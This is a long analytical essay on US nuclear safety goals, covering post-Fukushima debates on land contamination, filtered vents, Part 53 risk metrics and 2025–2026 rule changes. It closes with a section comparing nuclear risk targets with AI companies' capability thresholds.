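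Under the NRC's review plan for small water-cooled designs, staff examine the risk from a single module and, separately, accidents that could affect several. An industry method for other advanced designs counts accidents per plant-year, with all the modules included. Counting by plant seems better because modules that share a building, a control room and a crew are unlikely to fail independently. A company also should not be able to improve its result by dividing the same power among more reactors.

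### Limits for a site or a fleet

The argument for a site limit is similar. A family living beside four reactors bears the risk from all of them, even if each one meets its own target. One company usually controls the whole site and could decide where to reduce the risk most cheaply. The main drawback is that a site limit could stop the company from adding a new, safer reactor beside old ones and lead it to build elsewhere, which would leave more people living near a reactor. A regulator could avoid this by letting the company offset the new risk with improvements to the old reactors.

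A fleet limit would instead address the combined risk from all of a country's reactors. With a fixed target per reactor, a country that triples its fleet triples its expected accidents. One accident can also affect the whole industry, as when Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima. Fallout reaches people far beyond those a local limit protects. Lelieveld and colleagues calculated that, on average, more than 90 percent of the caesium-137 from a major accident would travel over 50 kilometres and about half over 1,000, so people in western Europe bear some risk from reactors in several countries.

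But a fleet limit is difficult to apply to an individual plant. A new reactor in Texas would reduce the risk allowed at an old one in Ohio, although nothing in Ohio had changed, and an average across the fleet could hide one very dangerous plant. A larger fleet also produces more electricity, so building more reactors does not change the expected cost of accidents per megawatt-hour. Bizet and Lévêque estimated that cost at about €1.7, even on their pessimistic assumption of one large release per 10,000 reactor-years.

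These are good reasons not to put a fleet limit in a plant's licence, but a regulator can still use one to choose the target for each reactor. The Atomic Industrial Forum derived its core damage limit this way in 1981. A government that planned 300 reactors and still wanted no more than one core damage accident a century would have to limit each reactor's chance of core damage to one in 30,000 per year. It would be easier to set that limit before companies had designed the reactors.

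## Land contamination and economic loss in US safety decisions, after 2011

A fleet limit would control how often accidents happen, but not how much land each one contaminates or how much money it costs. These were the main losses at Fukushima, where about 150,000 people were still evacuees two years later. After the accident, American regulators had to decide whether their safety goals, which limit the risk of death, should also cover such losses.

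### How a plant can pass while people lose their homes

If everyone within 10 miles leaves before a release arrives and never moves back, the people covered by the two health objectives receive no dose. The plant then meets both objectives, regardless of how many people have lost their homes.

Evacuation is only part of the explanation, because the health objectives are lenient even if people stay. An average dose of 5 rem raises a person's chance of a fatal cancer by a quarter of a percentage point. If a release like this happens once in 10,000 years, the yearly risk is 2.5 in 10 million, an eighth of what the cancer objective allows. But 5 rem is more than enough for the authorities to move people out. According to Travers, the federal guidance that NRC analysts used calls for doing so if people would receive more than 2 rem in the first year or more than 0.5 rem in any later year. Many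 accidents would therefore expose people to enough radiation that the authorities would move them, but not enough for the plant to miss its objective.

### What the NRC had considered before Fukushima

The NRC had known for decades that its safety goals did not cover land contamination. In 1985, the staff group evaluating the trial goals advised leaving out losses that were hard to price, and the 1986 policy set its objectives only in terms of deaths. In 1997, according to the NRC, the staff reminded the commissioners of this omission and noted that Chernobyl had shown land contamination could be a major effect of an accident on society.

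Travers considered adding a land contamination goal in 2000. He thought it would send a clear message, but most plants' risk assessments had never calculated land contamination, and the available models predicted it poorly far from the plant. He instead recommended adding a sentence to the policy saying that there should be no adverse impact on the environment. That standard was too strict to meet, and its wording was too vague to apply. The Commission rejected the whole revision, including this sentence, in 2001.

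The NRC counts damage to land in its cost-benefit analysis. Until 1995, its value of $1,000 per person-rem was meant to cover property damage as well as health effects. The NRC then raised the value to $2,000 and limited it to health effects, so analysts had to estimate property damage separately. But they do this only after a proposed backfit has passed the test of a "substantial increase" in protection, which concerns health and security. A device that halved the area of land lost in an accident but saved few lives could therefore be rejected before analysts considered the land.

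The NRC also considers property damage in environmental reviews, such as those for renewing a plant's licence. These reviews can show that a safety improvement is worth its cost, but the NRC cannot require the improvement on that basis alone.

### Three options and a divided committee

In August 2012 the NRC's executive director for operations, Borchardt (2012), in *Consideration of Economic Consequences within the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Framework*, gave the commissioners three options:

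1. Keep the current practice and update the numbers on the existing schedule.
2. Improve the guidance on estimating economic losses across the whole agency, without changing the rules.
3. Explore changes to the rules themselves, possibly including a policy on property damage modelled on the safety goals.

One version of the third option would have exempted measures against economic loss from the backfit tests, as the NRC does for adequate protection, so it could have required owners to protect land whatever the cost. A milder version would have let a proposal pass the first test by substantially reducing either the danger to health or the economic loss outside the plant, but the proposal would still have had to be worth its cost. The milder version would have closed the gap at the screening stage without giving the protection of land the same legal status as the protection of human life.

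Another idea was to value the land around each plant separately. When the NRC considers a change for a whole class of reactors, it uses typical values for the class. If it calculated the losses at each site, it might require a device only at the plants where nearby losses would be largest.

Borchardt's staff recommended the second option. They thought the existing approach was sound, as had the NRC task force that reviewed the accident in 2011. The task force had reasoned that a plant that prevents core damage and limits its effects will release little radioactive material and contaminate little land. That is true, but it doesn't establish how much prevention is enough. If the NRC decides that by counting deaths, it may stop well before further protection of land ceases to be worth the money.

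The industry was content with the first option, the status quo, and perhaps with the second. In *Consideration of Economic Consequences within the NRC's Regulatory Framework*, a presentation for the Nuclear Energy Institute, Andersen (2012) said the status quo "makes sense" and wanted more detail on the second option.

Most of the NRC's outside experts preferred the third option. In the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Consideration of Economic Consequences within the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Framework* (2012), a letter of 13 November, they argued that the focus on health had worked, because risk assessments and the accident record both showed that deaths outside a plant were very unlikely. They said that contaminated land and economic loss therefore made up more of the remaining risk, and that NRC policy had given them less attention. The committee suggested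 that the NRC might set objectives for economic losses alongside the health objectives, or a separate goal for contaminated land and water. It also wanted the NRC to consider this together with several related questions, including guidance on filters for containment vents.

Three members disagreed, including the chairman, Sam Armijo, who had signed the letter. They thought that an exploration would be hard to stop once it began, might end by giving land the same weight as health, and would take staff away from protecting health for several years. In their view, Congress had already dealt with economic losses through the Price-Anderson Act, which provides for compensation after a nuclear accident, and plant owners carried insurance.

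The point about staff time is fair, although the difference was small. Borchardt estimated that the third option would need five to seven extra people a year from 2014, compared with three or four for the second. The argument from insurance is weaker. Compensation helps people after they have lost their homes, but it does little to prevent the loss. The Act also caps what the industry has to pay, so an owner has less reason to prevent damage above the cap.

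On 20 March 2013 the Commission chose the second option. It added that economic consequences should not be "equivalent in regulatory character" to adequate protection. This ruled out the strongest version of the third option, but it did not apply to the milder version, which would have left adequate protection unchanged. The staff also had to look for gaps in the agency's cost-benefit practice before writing new guidance. Satorius (2014) sent the Commission the results in *Regulatory Gap Analysis of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cost-Benefit Regulations*.

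### The case for a filter

The Commission had made its first decision on filtered vents only a day earlier. The reactors that melted at Fukushima had a relatively small containment, called Mark I, in which pressure can rise quickly after an accident. Many American boiling water reactors have Mark I containments or their successor, Mark II. In March 2012 the NRC ordered the owners of these reactors to install reliable vents, so that operators could relieve pressure before the core was damaged. If operators opened the same vents after a core melt, much more radioactive material would escape than if the vents had filters.

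In November 2012 the NRC staff recommended strengthening the vents so that they would work during a core melt, and adding filters to them. The staff had compared this option with leaving the March order as it was, strengthening the vents without adding filters, and letting each owner prove that its own combination of equipment would hold back the radioactive material.

The NRC staff's best estimates were that filters would cost more than they were worth. But in *Regulatory Analysis and Backfitting for the Consideration of Additional Requirements*, the staff called these results very sensitive to the assumptions, and also weighed factors they could not express in money. Considering the estimates and these factors together, they judged filters to be a substantial improvement that justified its cost. They argued that filters would strengthen defence in depth where the containment was vulnerable.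 The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents* quotes the staff's view that, of the options, filters would also give the most regulatory certainty and take effect soonest.

A rough calculation shows why the assumptions mattered so much. Power Magazine reported that the NRC put the cost of filtered vents at up to $15 million, while others put it at $30 million or more. The last two columns of the table show how much damage the filter would have to prevent in each accident to pay for itself, assuming these costs are for one reactor with 25 years left to run and ignoring discounting.

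| Yearly chance of an accident in which the filter helps | Chance over 25 years | Break-even loss, $15 million filter | Break-even loss, $30 million filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 400 | $6 billion | $12 billion |
| 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 2,000 | $30 billion | $60 billion |
| 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 8,000 | $120 billion | $240 billion |

Health benefits would make up little of this. If the filter spared the population 500,000 person-rem, the NRC would have valued the benefit at $1 billion, using its rate of $2,000 per person-rem. In the middle row, the other $29 billion would have to come from avoided losses of land, property and business. The decision therefore depended mainly on the frequency of severe accidents and the cost of contaminated land, both of which analysts estimate badly.

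This gives the staff a good reason to look beyond their best estimate, but reasons without a dollar value are easy to apply too broadly. In a later paper on such factors, the NRC staff conceded that the lack of specific guidance had created a perception that these factors could be used arbitrarily, and proposed methods for handling them.

### From a recommendation to a refusal

On 19 March 2013 the Commission ordered the stronger vents and told the staff to develop a separate rule on filtering. Beyond Nuclear's *NRC Commissioners Vote Down Their Staff Recommendation*, an account by an anti-nuclear group, reports that the commissioners voted four to one against ordering filters immediately, with only the chairman, Allison Macfarlane, in favor. William Ostendorff, William Magwood and George Apostolakis preferred the slower process of writing a rule, and Kristine Svinicki opposed the filter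 order.

In Common Dreams' *Nuclear Regulator Majority Vote Disregards Agency Staff Safety Recommendation* (2013), Paul Gunter of Beyond Nuclear complained that the NRC was presenting a flat denial as a delay. "Delay" was a fair description at the time, since three of the four commissioners in the majority still wanted the staff to work on filtering, but the result was a denial, as Gunter had said.

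The staff reversed themselves in June 2015. Borchardt's successor, Satorius, gave three reasons in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* (2015). First, a more detailed risk assessment had produced a lower estimate of how often a long loss of power would damage the core. Second, the staff were more confident in their calculations, so they gave less weight to the remaining uncertainty. Third, owners were already planning to pump water into the reactor or containment after a core melt. The water would cool the molten fuel and could stop it from melting through the containment's steel liner. A filter on the vent would not catch material that escaped through a hole in the liner.

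The last reason is strong because water prevents a kind of failure that a filter cannot, and it also reduces the release. Operators can also vent through the pool of water at the bottom of the containment, which traps some of the radioactive material. With both measures in place, a filter would have less to catch.

The health objectives decided the matter, though. The staff found no risk of early death in any of the cases they analysed, and the risk of fatal cancer was less than a tenth of the NRC's limit. The accident they tested met both objectives even if they assumed that people only sheltered indoors and nobody evacuated. A filter could not substantially reduce a risk that was already so low. The staff also found that using a filter as well as water would further reduce land contamination and economic losses, but these benefits could not count towards a threshold based on deaths.

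The staff still proposed a rule that would have made the stronger vents and the ability to add water general requirements, but would not have required filters. The Commission declined to adopt it. According to Three Mile Island Alert's *Markey* (2015), a press release from Senator Edward Markey, the Commission voted three to one in August against seeking public comment on the question, with Jeff Baran dissenting. The 2013 order for stronger vents stayed in force.

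Sweden and Finland would have judged a filter differently, because they limit the caesium a plant may release. Keeping a release below that limit would count in the filter's favor even if it saved no lives.

### Measuring the loss to society

Researchers have proposed several ways to include land contamination and economic loss in a safety goal. In their 2014 work on an updated societal risk goal, Bier and colleagues looked at how many people an accident would force to relocate. In *Insights into the Societal Risk of Nuclear Power Plant Accidents*, Denning and Mubayi (2016) expressed the losses in money to compare reactor accidents with hurricanes and other disasters.

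The choice of measure changes which plants look dangerous. Suppose two identical reactors each have a release once in 100,000 years that makes 1,000 square kilometres uninhabitable. One is in farming country, where 20,000 people live on that land, and the other is near a city, where 800,000 do. Suppose also that each displaced person adds $300,000 in lost property and business.

| Average per year | Rural plant | Plant near a city |
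|---|---|---|
| One person's risk of cancer death | Same | Same |
| Land lost | 0.01 km² | 0.01 km² |
| People displaced | 0.2 | 8 |
| Economic loss | $60,000 | $2.4 million |

A goal that counted either displaced people or monetary losses would answer Commissioner Bernthal's complaint that a reactor in Central Park could meet the NRC's goals. Analysts can compare monetary losses directly with the cost of a filter, but this measure gives more weight to losing an expensive suburb than a poor town with the same population. Counting people avoids this problem, but it ignores farmland and treats someone who leaves for a month like someone who never returns, unless the goal also considers how long people are away.

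A regulator could derive the limit from how often the country would tolerate such an accident. If Americans would accept one accident every 1,000 years that displaced 100,000 people, and all 94 reactors shared the allowance equally, each could have one about every 94,000 years. This is close to the existing LERF target of one in 100,000 years, but the new limit would also include late releases.

### Objections to a land or economic goal

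Predictions of how much land an accident would contaminate are still uncertain, as Travers worried in 2000, because they require modeling the weather and the clean-up as well as the reactor. But the NRC already makes these predictions when it compares a backfit's cost with its benefit, and its staff calculated high and low estimates of property damage when they evaluated the filters. If the models are good enough to inform the decision to reject the filters, they should be good enough for a land contamination goal that, like the existing safety goals, is not a legal limit.

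Some opponents also think the NRC should limit itself to protecting health because that is what the law requires. The law does put health first, but the advisory committee pointed out that the NRC also has the authority to make rules that prevent property damage outside a plant. Whether to use that authority is a question of priorities.

One objection to an economic safety goal is that much of the economic loss comes from the government's rules for moving people. Suppose each member of a family would receive 10 rem over a lifetime by staying, and moving costs $300,000 per person. The government would pay $30,000 for each person-rem it averts, 15 times the $2,000 that the NRC was willing to make plant owners spend in 2012. If the government let people stay at somewhat higher doses, fewer would lose their homes, and a plant could meet an economic goal without any change to the reactor.

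This is a good reason to review the relocation rules, but not to leave the losses out of a safety goal, because after a real accident the authorities will apply whatever rules they have, and many people will not want to live on contaminated land even if allowed to. A regulator who doesn't want the result to depend on those rules can limit the release itself, in becquerels of caesium.

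## Targets for advanced reactors and the rewriting of NRC rules, 2019–2026

The NRC's working target of one core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years is meant for reactors with a solid core. Some reactors that American companies now want to build do not have one, and since 2019 the NRC and the industry have been looking for targets that fit them. The NRC has also begun to rewrite its reactor rules as a whole, and some of the changes affect how it can use its safety goals.

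### Why core damage does not fit every reactor

In a water-cooled reactor, core damage is a useful warning threshold because nearly all the radioactive material stays in the fuel until the metal tubes burst or the pellets melt. In a molten-salt reactor, the uranium is usually part of a liquid salt that also carries away the heat. Because this fuel is molten during normal operation, "core melt" does not describe an accident. A serious accident might not involve the core. Radioactive gases bubble out of the salt during operation and collect in a separate treatment system, and a leak there could expose people outside the plant while the reactor ran normally.

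In its replies to comments on its new reactor rules, the NRC (2026) accepted that core damage may be impossible to define meaningfully for some advanced reactor designs. *Risk Metrics Options for Advanced Reactor Risk Analysis*, a review by the consultancy Jensen Hughes, describes a similar problem with the large early release frequency, since the idea of a "large" release may no longer apply to reactors that contain much less radioactive material.

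The CDF figure of one in 10,000 was a judgement about how often a core melt would be tolerable in a large water-cooled reactor. If a designer replaced CDF with another measure, such as the frequency of salt leaking out of the reactor vessel, the old figure would have no particular justification, because a salt leak could be much more or less serious than a core melt. The alternative is to compare the frequency of each accident with the harm it causes, as Farmer did in 1967.

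### The frequency-consequence method

American utilities developed such a method with support from the Department of Energy. The Nuclear Energy Institute published it in August 2019 as NEI 18-04, and the NRC later endorsed it in Regulatory Guide 1.233. The applicant works through these steps:

1. List the accident sequences with a PRA and group similar ones into families.
2. Estimate how often each family occurs per plant-year, counting all the reactors in the plant together, and what dose someone at the site boundary would receive in the following 30 days.
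3. Plot each family on a graph and compare it with a target line.
4. Classify the plant's equipment by how much it does to keep the families below the line.
5. Add up the risk from all the families and compare the total with the QHOs.

The applicant must also show that the plant has enough defence in depth. The line passes through these points:

| Frequency per plant-year | Dose the line allows | Origin of the dose |
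|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 rem | Legal limit on the public's yearly dose |
| 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 rem | Dose at which authorities start to consider evacuation |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 rem | Reference dose in the NRC's siting rules |
| 5 in 10 million | 750 rem | A dose that would kill nearly everyone who received it |

The line's lowest point comes from the NRC's early-death objective, which limits a person's yearly risk of death from a reactor accident to 5 in 10 million. If a dose is certain to kill, that risk equals the accident's yearly frequency. At frequencies below one in 10,000 per year, an accident with ten times the dose has to be about 36 times rarer. The British dose bands require it to be only ten times rarer, so the American line gives more weight to large accidents.

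Suppose a pipe in a molten-salt reactor leaks once in 1,000 years, and the cooler on the tank that catches the salt fails 1 time in 100. Both would happen together once in 100,000 years, exposing someone at the site boundary to 40 rem. The target line, drawn on a graph with logarithmic scales, allows about 110 rem at that frequency, so this sequence of events is acceptable. If the cooler failed 1 time in 5, the sequence would occur once in 5,000 years, and the line allows only about 15 rem at that frequency. Because the plant depends on a reliable cooler, the designer would normally classify it as safety-related, which brings the strictest requirements for quality and testing. The designer must then analyse design basis accidents in which only the safety-related equipment works, and show that the dose stays below 25 rem.

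The total must be checked because a family can be well below the line and still account for part of the permitted risk. A dose of 40 rem raises a person's chance of dying of cancer by 2 percentage points. If that dose occurs once in 100,000 years, the yearly risk is 2 in 10 million, a tenth of the cancer objective. Twenty such families would all pass on the graph, but together they would give someone at the boundary twice the permitted risk. But the objective covers the average person within 10 miles, who would receive a lower dose. Grouping the sequences and adding them up also makes it harder to pass by splitting one accident into many variants.

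Regulatory Guide 1.233 says the line is not a regulatory limit. Applicants use it to see which accidents and equipment matter most and how much margin there is. This is sensible for a new kind of reactor, since nobody has decades of data on how often parts such as salt pumps fail. But applicants who want quick approval will probably treat the line as a limit anyway. Fingleton found that British operators did this with their safety objectives.

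As with the QHOs, neither the method's line nor its final check accounts for how many people live near the plant or how much land a release would contaminate.

### How the health objectives entered Part 53 and left it

According to an NRC analysis, the legal mandate for new rules dates from 14 January 2019, when the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act became law. The Act gave the NRC until the end of 2027 to write a licensing framework for any reactor technology that companies could use instead of the existing rules. This framework became Part 53 of the NRC's regulations. *Stakeholder Consensus on Proposed Part 53 Major Topics* (2025), from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes advanced reactors, reports that the Commission approved a plan for the rule in October 2020 and that the staff submitted a draft on 1 March 2023.

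The staff's draft turned the QHOs into a requirement. Since 1986 they had been goals that no plant had to meet, and in 1990 the Commission had declined to use them as licensing standards. A reason for the change was that the older rules limit total risk indirectly, through many specific requirements for water-cooled reactors, so a new framework that drops most of those requirements needs another way to limit it. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance made this argument for keeping some cumulative measure of risk, though it wanted applicants to be free to use qualitative measures too.

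Opponents argued that a performance-based rule should set results that someone can check. Stein (2022), in *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation*, objected to the QHOs on behalf of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power. The institute's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53* says that the health effects are too small to measure in real time, so nobody could comply. Nobody could detect an extra risk of 2 in a million in a town's death records. CDF and every other accident target in use can't be measured directly either, because all of them are calculated, so the objection would rule out any numerical limit on severe accidents.

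One commissioner deleted the paragraph containing the numbers from the staff's draft, objecting that it would set "risk-based limits", contrary to the 1990 policy. On 4 March 2024 the Commission rejected the paragraph. It told the staff in a memorandum that each applicant should propose its own comprehensive measure of the plant's risk and describe the method behind it. Utility Dive reported praise from senators of both parties.

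The commissioners voted for the final rule on 26 March 2026, according to *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. The NRC published the rule in the Federal Register on 30 March as *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), and it took effect on 29 April.

Section 53.220(b), in the eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, replaced the QHOs. It requires an applicant's risk analysis to include "comprehensive risk metrics that satisfy associated risk performance objectives". The objectives must be acceptable to the NRC and "provide an appropriate level of safety". A metric is the quantity measured, such as the yearly risk of cancer death for the average person within 10 miles of the plant, and an objective is the value it must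 not exceed, such as 2 in a million.

The final rule gives a risk target more legal force than the 1986 policy did, but does not set a number for it. To get a licence under Part 53, a company must have a risk objective that its plant meets, which the older rules do not require. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) called the requirement a departure from how the NRC had used risk measures.

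### The NRC's answers to its critics

The NRC received 152 submissions on the proposed rule, and many of them concerned this provision. One commenter wanted "an actual number set" of acceptable risk, another wanted the QHOs back in the text, and a third called the provision a "back-door" way of bringing them in. The NRC told all three much the same thing, that the QHOs are one acceptable way to comply and applicants may propose others.

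The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that such an open requirement was subjective and would make it harder to ensure that new reactors were as safe as existing ones. The NRC replied that the rule was clear enough for that purpose. The reply is weak, because the rule doesn't specify how safe existing reactors are or how to compare a new one with them. The reply also confirms that the NRC isn't asking for new reactors to be safer than existing ones. Its 2024 proposal aimed at "an equivalent level of safety" to that of operating plants, so new designs still have no stricter goal of the kind Commissioner Asselstine wanted in 1986.

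Industry groups, by contrast, worried that the provision was too demanding. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to move it into guidance so that each type of reactor could use a suitable measure. It suggested that makers of water-cooled reactors might keep CDF and LERF, while makers of very small reactors might instead limit the dose in the worst accident. It said that several of these small reactors should have no credible accident that exposed anyone off site to more than 100 rem, roughly the lowest dose that can kill quickly. The NRC agreed that applicants could propose such measures but kept the requirement in the rule, because moving it would remove "a foundational element" of the framework.

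Another commenter pointed out that the NRC's existing measures had taken years of research and several layers of approval. The commenter argued that no company could expect to get a new one approved as part of a single application, so applicants would fall back on the QHOs, which the Commission had supposedly removed. The NRC disagreed that the QHOs would become requirements in practice. The commenter is probably right, at least for the first few applicants. The NRC itself gave up trying to define a large release, and a company with investors to pay is unlikely to attempt something similar when the QHOs are available and most designs would meet them easily.

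Several commenters also found the NRC's vocabulary confusing. The agency answered that "adequate protection" is the legal minimum for the whole plant, that an "appropriate level of safety" applies only to the applicant's risk objective, and that no single requirement decides whether a plant is "safe enough". The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* still lists the lack of a clear definition of "safe enough" as the rule's first shortcoming, although the think tank had opposed the most obvious candidate for that definition. The two positions are consistent if it wants a different number, but any number that covers rare accidents would depend on the same kind of calculation.

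In its one substantial change, the NRC now lets applicants use other systematic risk evaluations instead of a PRA, or combine the two. This makes sense for a very small reactor whose worst accident would give too low a dose to harm anyone, because the accident's frequency then doesn't matter. It is riskier for larger designs, because an evaluation without frequencies cannot show that total risk is below 2 in a million.

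### What Part 53 asks of a risk assessment

K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes PRA as largely complementary under the older rules but central under Part 53, where it informs equipment classification, emergency planning and security planning.

The NRC's *Part 53* lists older requirements that no longer apply, including the single failure criterion. This criterion makes designers assume that any one component may fail when a safety system is needed, however unlikely that is. Without it, a designer who badly underestimates how often a valve sticks could leave out the second valve that the older rules would have required. As a weaker safeguard, Part 53 prohibits a plant from relying exclusively on one engineered feature, human action or programme to deal with the whole range of accidents.

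The NRC's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), draft guide DG-1443, is meant to make the requirement more predictable. It describes methods the NRC staff would accept for developing metrics and objectives. The agency published it for comment on 20 August 2026, with a deadline of 21 September, and plans to issue it as Regulatory Guide 1.263. The day after publishing the draft, the agency announced *Evaluations of Risk Assessments for Risk-Informed Decision-Making for Regulatory Applications* (2026), draft instructions to its staff on how to review PRAs and the alternatives to them.

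A regulatory guide doesn't bind anyone, but a company that follows it doesn't have to defend its own approach. Because the rule contains no number, the guide could in practice set the limit on how much risk new reactors may pose. The NRC can also revise a guide more easily than a rule, which is useful while experience with these reactors is limited. But this also means that future staff could loosen the accepted objectives without changing the law.

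### Executive Order 14300 and radiation protection

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to review and rewrite all its regulations. As part of that review, the NRC had to reconsider two long-standing principles of radiation protection: the assumption that cancer risk is proportional to dose, and the requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping the ALARA requirement but keeping the assumption that risk is proportional to dose.

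Keeping the proportional model matters because the safety goals' cancer objective depends on it. If the NRC had instead assumed that doses below 10 rem were harmless, a release that gave everyone within 10 miles 5 rem would cause no calculated cancers, and a plant could have such a release every ten years and still meet the objective.

ALARA mainly concerns the small doses that plants cause in normal operation, so dropping it would not change the accident calculations. Supporters of the change can point to the waste such a principle sometimes causes, like the filters Fingleton criticised in Britain. But the legal limit is far looser than the safety goal. A member of the public exposed to the full 0.1 rem a year would have a yearly cancer risk of about 5 in 100,000, which is 25 times the NRC's cancer objective. People near American plants receive much less than that, and modern plants would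 probably stay well below the limit even without ALARA. The rules, however, would no longer require owners to look for reasonable ways to keep doses that low.

### Licensing, oversight and siting

The other July proposal is the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It covers everything from construction permits to licence renewals and has a 45-day comment period. The NRC estimates that it would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting, or $802 million at a 7 percent discount rate. The NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026) comes from the 5 August public meeting on the proposal, one of three. Three of the proposed changes relate to the safety goals.

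The order calls for fixed thresholds so that safety assessments "focus on credible, realistic risks". The NRC would therefore define "design basis events" and "beyond design basis events", and a draft guide, DG-1454, would sort accidents into groups and set how thoroughly applicants must analyse each one. Applicants would then know when they have done enough analysis, which the old lists of credible accidents often left unclear. But the grouping depends on accurate hazard estimates. An analyst who trusted TEPCO's standard method would have put the tsunami that flooded Fukushima Daiichi in the group that needs the least analysis, or left it out entirely. "Data-backed" thresholds offer little protection against floods or earthquakes that occur, on average, at intervals longer than the records cover.

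Related NRC draft guides would apply a similar grading to the hazards at each site, so that equipment whose failure would do more harm would have to withstand rarer events. This is a better use of grading because it puts the strongest protection where underestimating a hazard would do the most harm.

The NRC would also let owners use calculated risk to show that a change to a plant does not cause a "more than minimal increase" in the chance of an accident or equipment failure. Owners can make such changes without asking the agency first. Meserve's worry about owners adjusting their risk models is more serious here, because the NRC would not review each calculation before owners acted on it. The proposal would also let applicants under the older rules replace prescriptive requirements with risk-based ones, which would extend some of the Part 53 approach to conventional reactors.

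The siting change matters most for the goals. The NRC would still prefer thinly populated areas but would allow a reactor in a more crowded one if an assessment compared the risks to society with the benefits and justified the site. Part 53 already allows this, even inside a densely populated centre of more than about 25,000 people. The QHOs would not keep reactors out of places like Central Park, so the Commission has relied on its siting rules to do that, and exceptions weaken this safeguard.

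There is a good case for some flexibility. A reactor with a hundredth of a large plant's radioactive material may pose less danger to a town than the large plant does to the countryside, and a reactor that supplies heat has to be near its customers. Assessing societal risk could also fill a gap in the 1986 policy, because the assessment would have to account for the number of people nearby. But the NRC has no numerical goal for societal risk to compare the result with, and it has not yet written guidance on how to make these assessments. Setting a goal before approving the first urban site would be safer than basing the goal on that site.

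### A smaller role for the advisory committee

The order also directed the NRC to cut the ACRS back to what its statute requires and to focus the committee's reviews on new or noteworthy issues. A rule narrowing those reviews is due in November 2026.

The case for the change is that the ACRS, a committee of part-time experts, adds little by reviewing the tenth copy of a reactor it has already examined. The change would do harm if it also reduced the committee's advice on general policy. The ACRS drafted the first trial goals and later pointed out several weaknesses in the ones the NRC adopted. The NRC often rejected its advice but had to explain why in public. Part 53 leaves the choice of risk objectives to applicants and the NRC staff, so independent review of those choices would be more useful now than when the numbers were fixed.

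## Nuclear safety goals as a model for AI risk targets, 2023–2026

Part 53 lets a reactor company propose its own measure of acceptable risk, but the NRC has to approve it. AI companies have set their own limits since 2023, mostly without a regulator's approval. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies with capability thresholds in 2023 and 2024. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, at which the company promises stronger safeguards. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to state when severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced.

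These early policies described what a dangerous AI model could do but set no limit on the probability that it would cause harm. Several researchers have looked to nuclear regulation for such a limit.

### What researchers took from nuclear regulation

The NRC uses its safety goals mainly to judge general requirements, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a similar approach for the most capable AI models. A company or regulator would first set a limit on risk, for example on how far a model may raise the chance that terrorists acquire a biological weapon. Analysts would then trace the steps from a model's abilities to that harm, and set a capability threshold at the level beyond which the risk would exceed the limit. Companies would base their decisions mainly on this threshold, with the risk limit as a further consideration, because they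 can test a model's abilities more reliably than they can estimate harm.

A risk limit can use the same unit for every danger. Without such a limit, a company might unknowingly accept 100 times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But it gives the company a reason to produce low estimates, as Meserve feared plant owners would. Koessler and her co-authors suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, so that nobody can easily steer the total estimate.

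The American cancer limit has been described as a "societal" threshold, but it is an average risk per person. An AI target modeled on it would share the weakness Commissioner Bernthal criticized, that the number of deaths allowed grows with the population exposed. The effect would be much larger for AI because a model can harm people anywhere, so its "vicinity" would be the whole world. For 8 billion people, the early-death limit of 5 in 10 million would allow an average of 4,000 deaths a year.

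*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison of four industries by Behrens and Özcan for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, borrowed the division of responsibilities. Behrens and Özcan found that governments usually define acceptable risk, companies have to prove that they meet the definition, and outside inspectors check. They are right that AI companies lack this kind of oversight, but they overstate how strict the American system is. They say the NRC requires operators to show a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 and a large release frequency below one in a million. The first figure is a benchmark that several plants missed in the 1990s, and the second is a guideline that the NRC never managed to define.

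In the forum post *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, Zamalloa-Chion (2025) borrowed the numbers themselves, listing nuclear targets beside those for bridges, aircraft and rockets. He argued that many people accept a chance of human extinction far higher than the risk regulators allow for a single person. He also did not want regulators to ask for "fake low probabilities". That is a danger if they copy a figure like one in a million without a way to calculate it.

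### Adapting the methods

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate AI risk using the basic approach of a nuclear PRA, but with broad probability bands, usually a factor of ten wide, instead of exact probabilities. For a given harm, an assessor multiplies the chance that a model has a dangerous ability, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that the misuse succeeds.

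Suppose a model certainly has the ability. The assessor puts the yearly chance of misuse between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and the chance of success between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The yearly chance of harm is then between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Reporting this range is honest, but the assessor could not use it to determine whether the model met a limit of 1 in 10,000.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that nuclear regulators use PRA alongside fixed lists of design basis accidents. All five industries covered in the paper combine the two approaches. The fixed tests are harder to copy for AI because developers don't design a model's internal logic piece by piece, so they can't show from the design how the model will behave.

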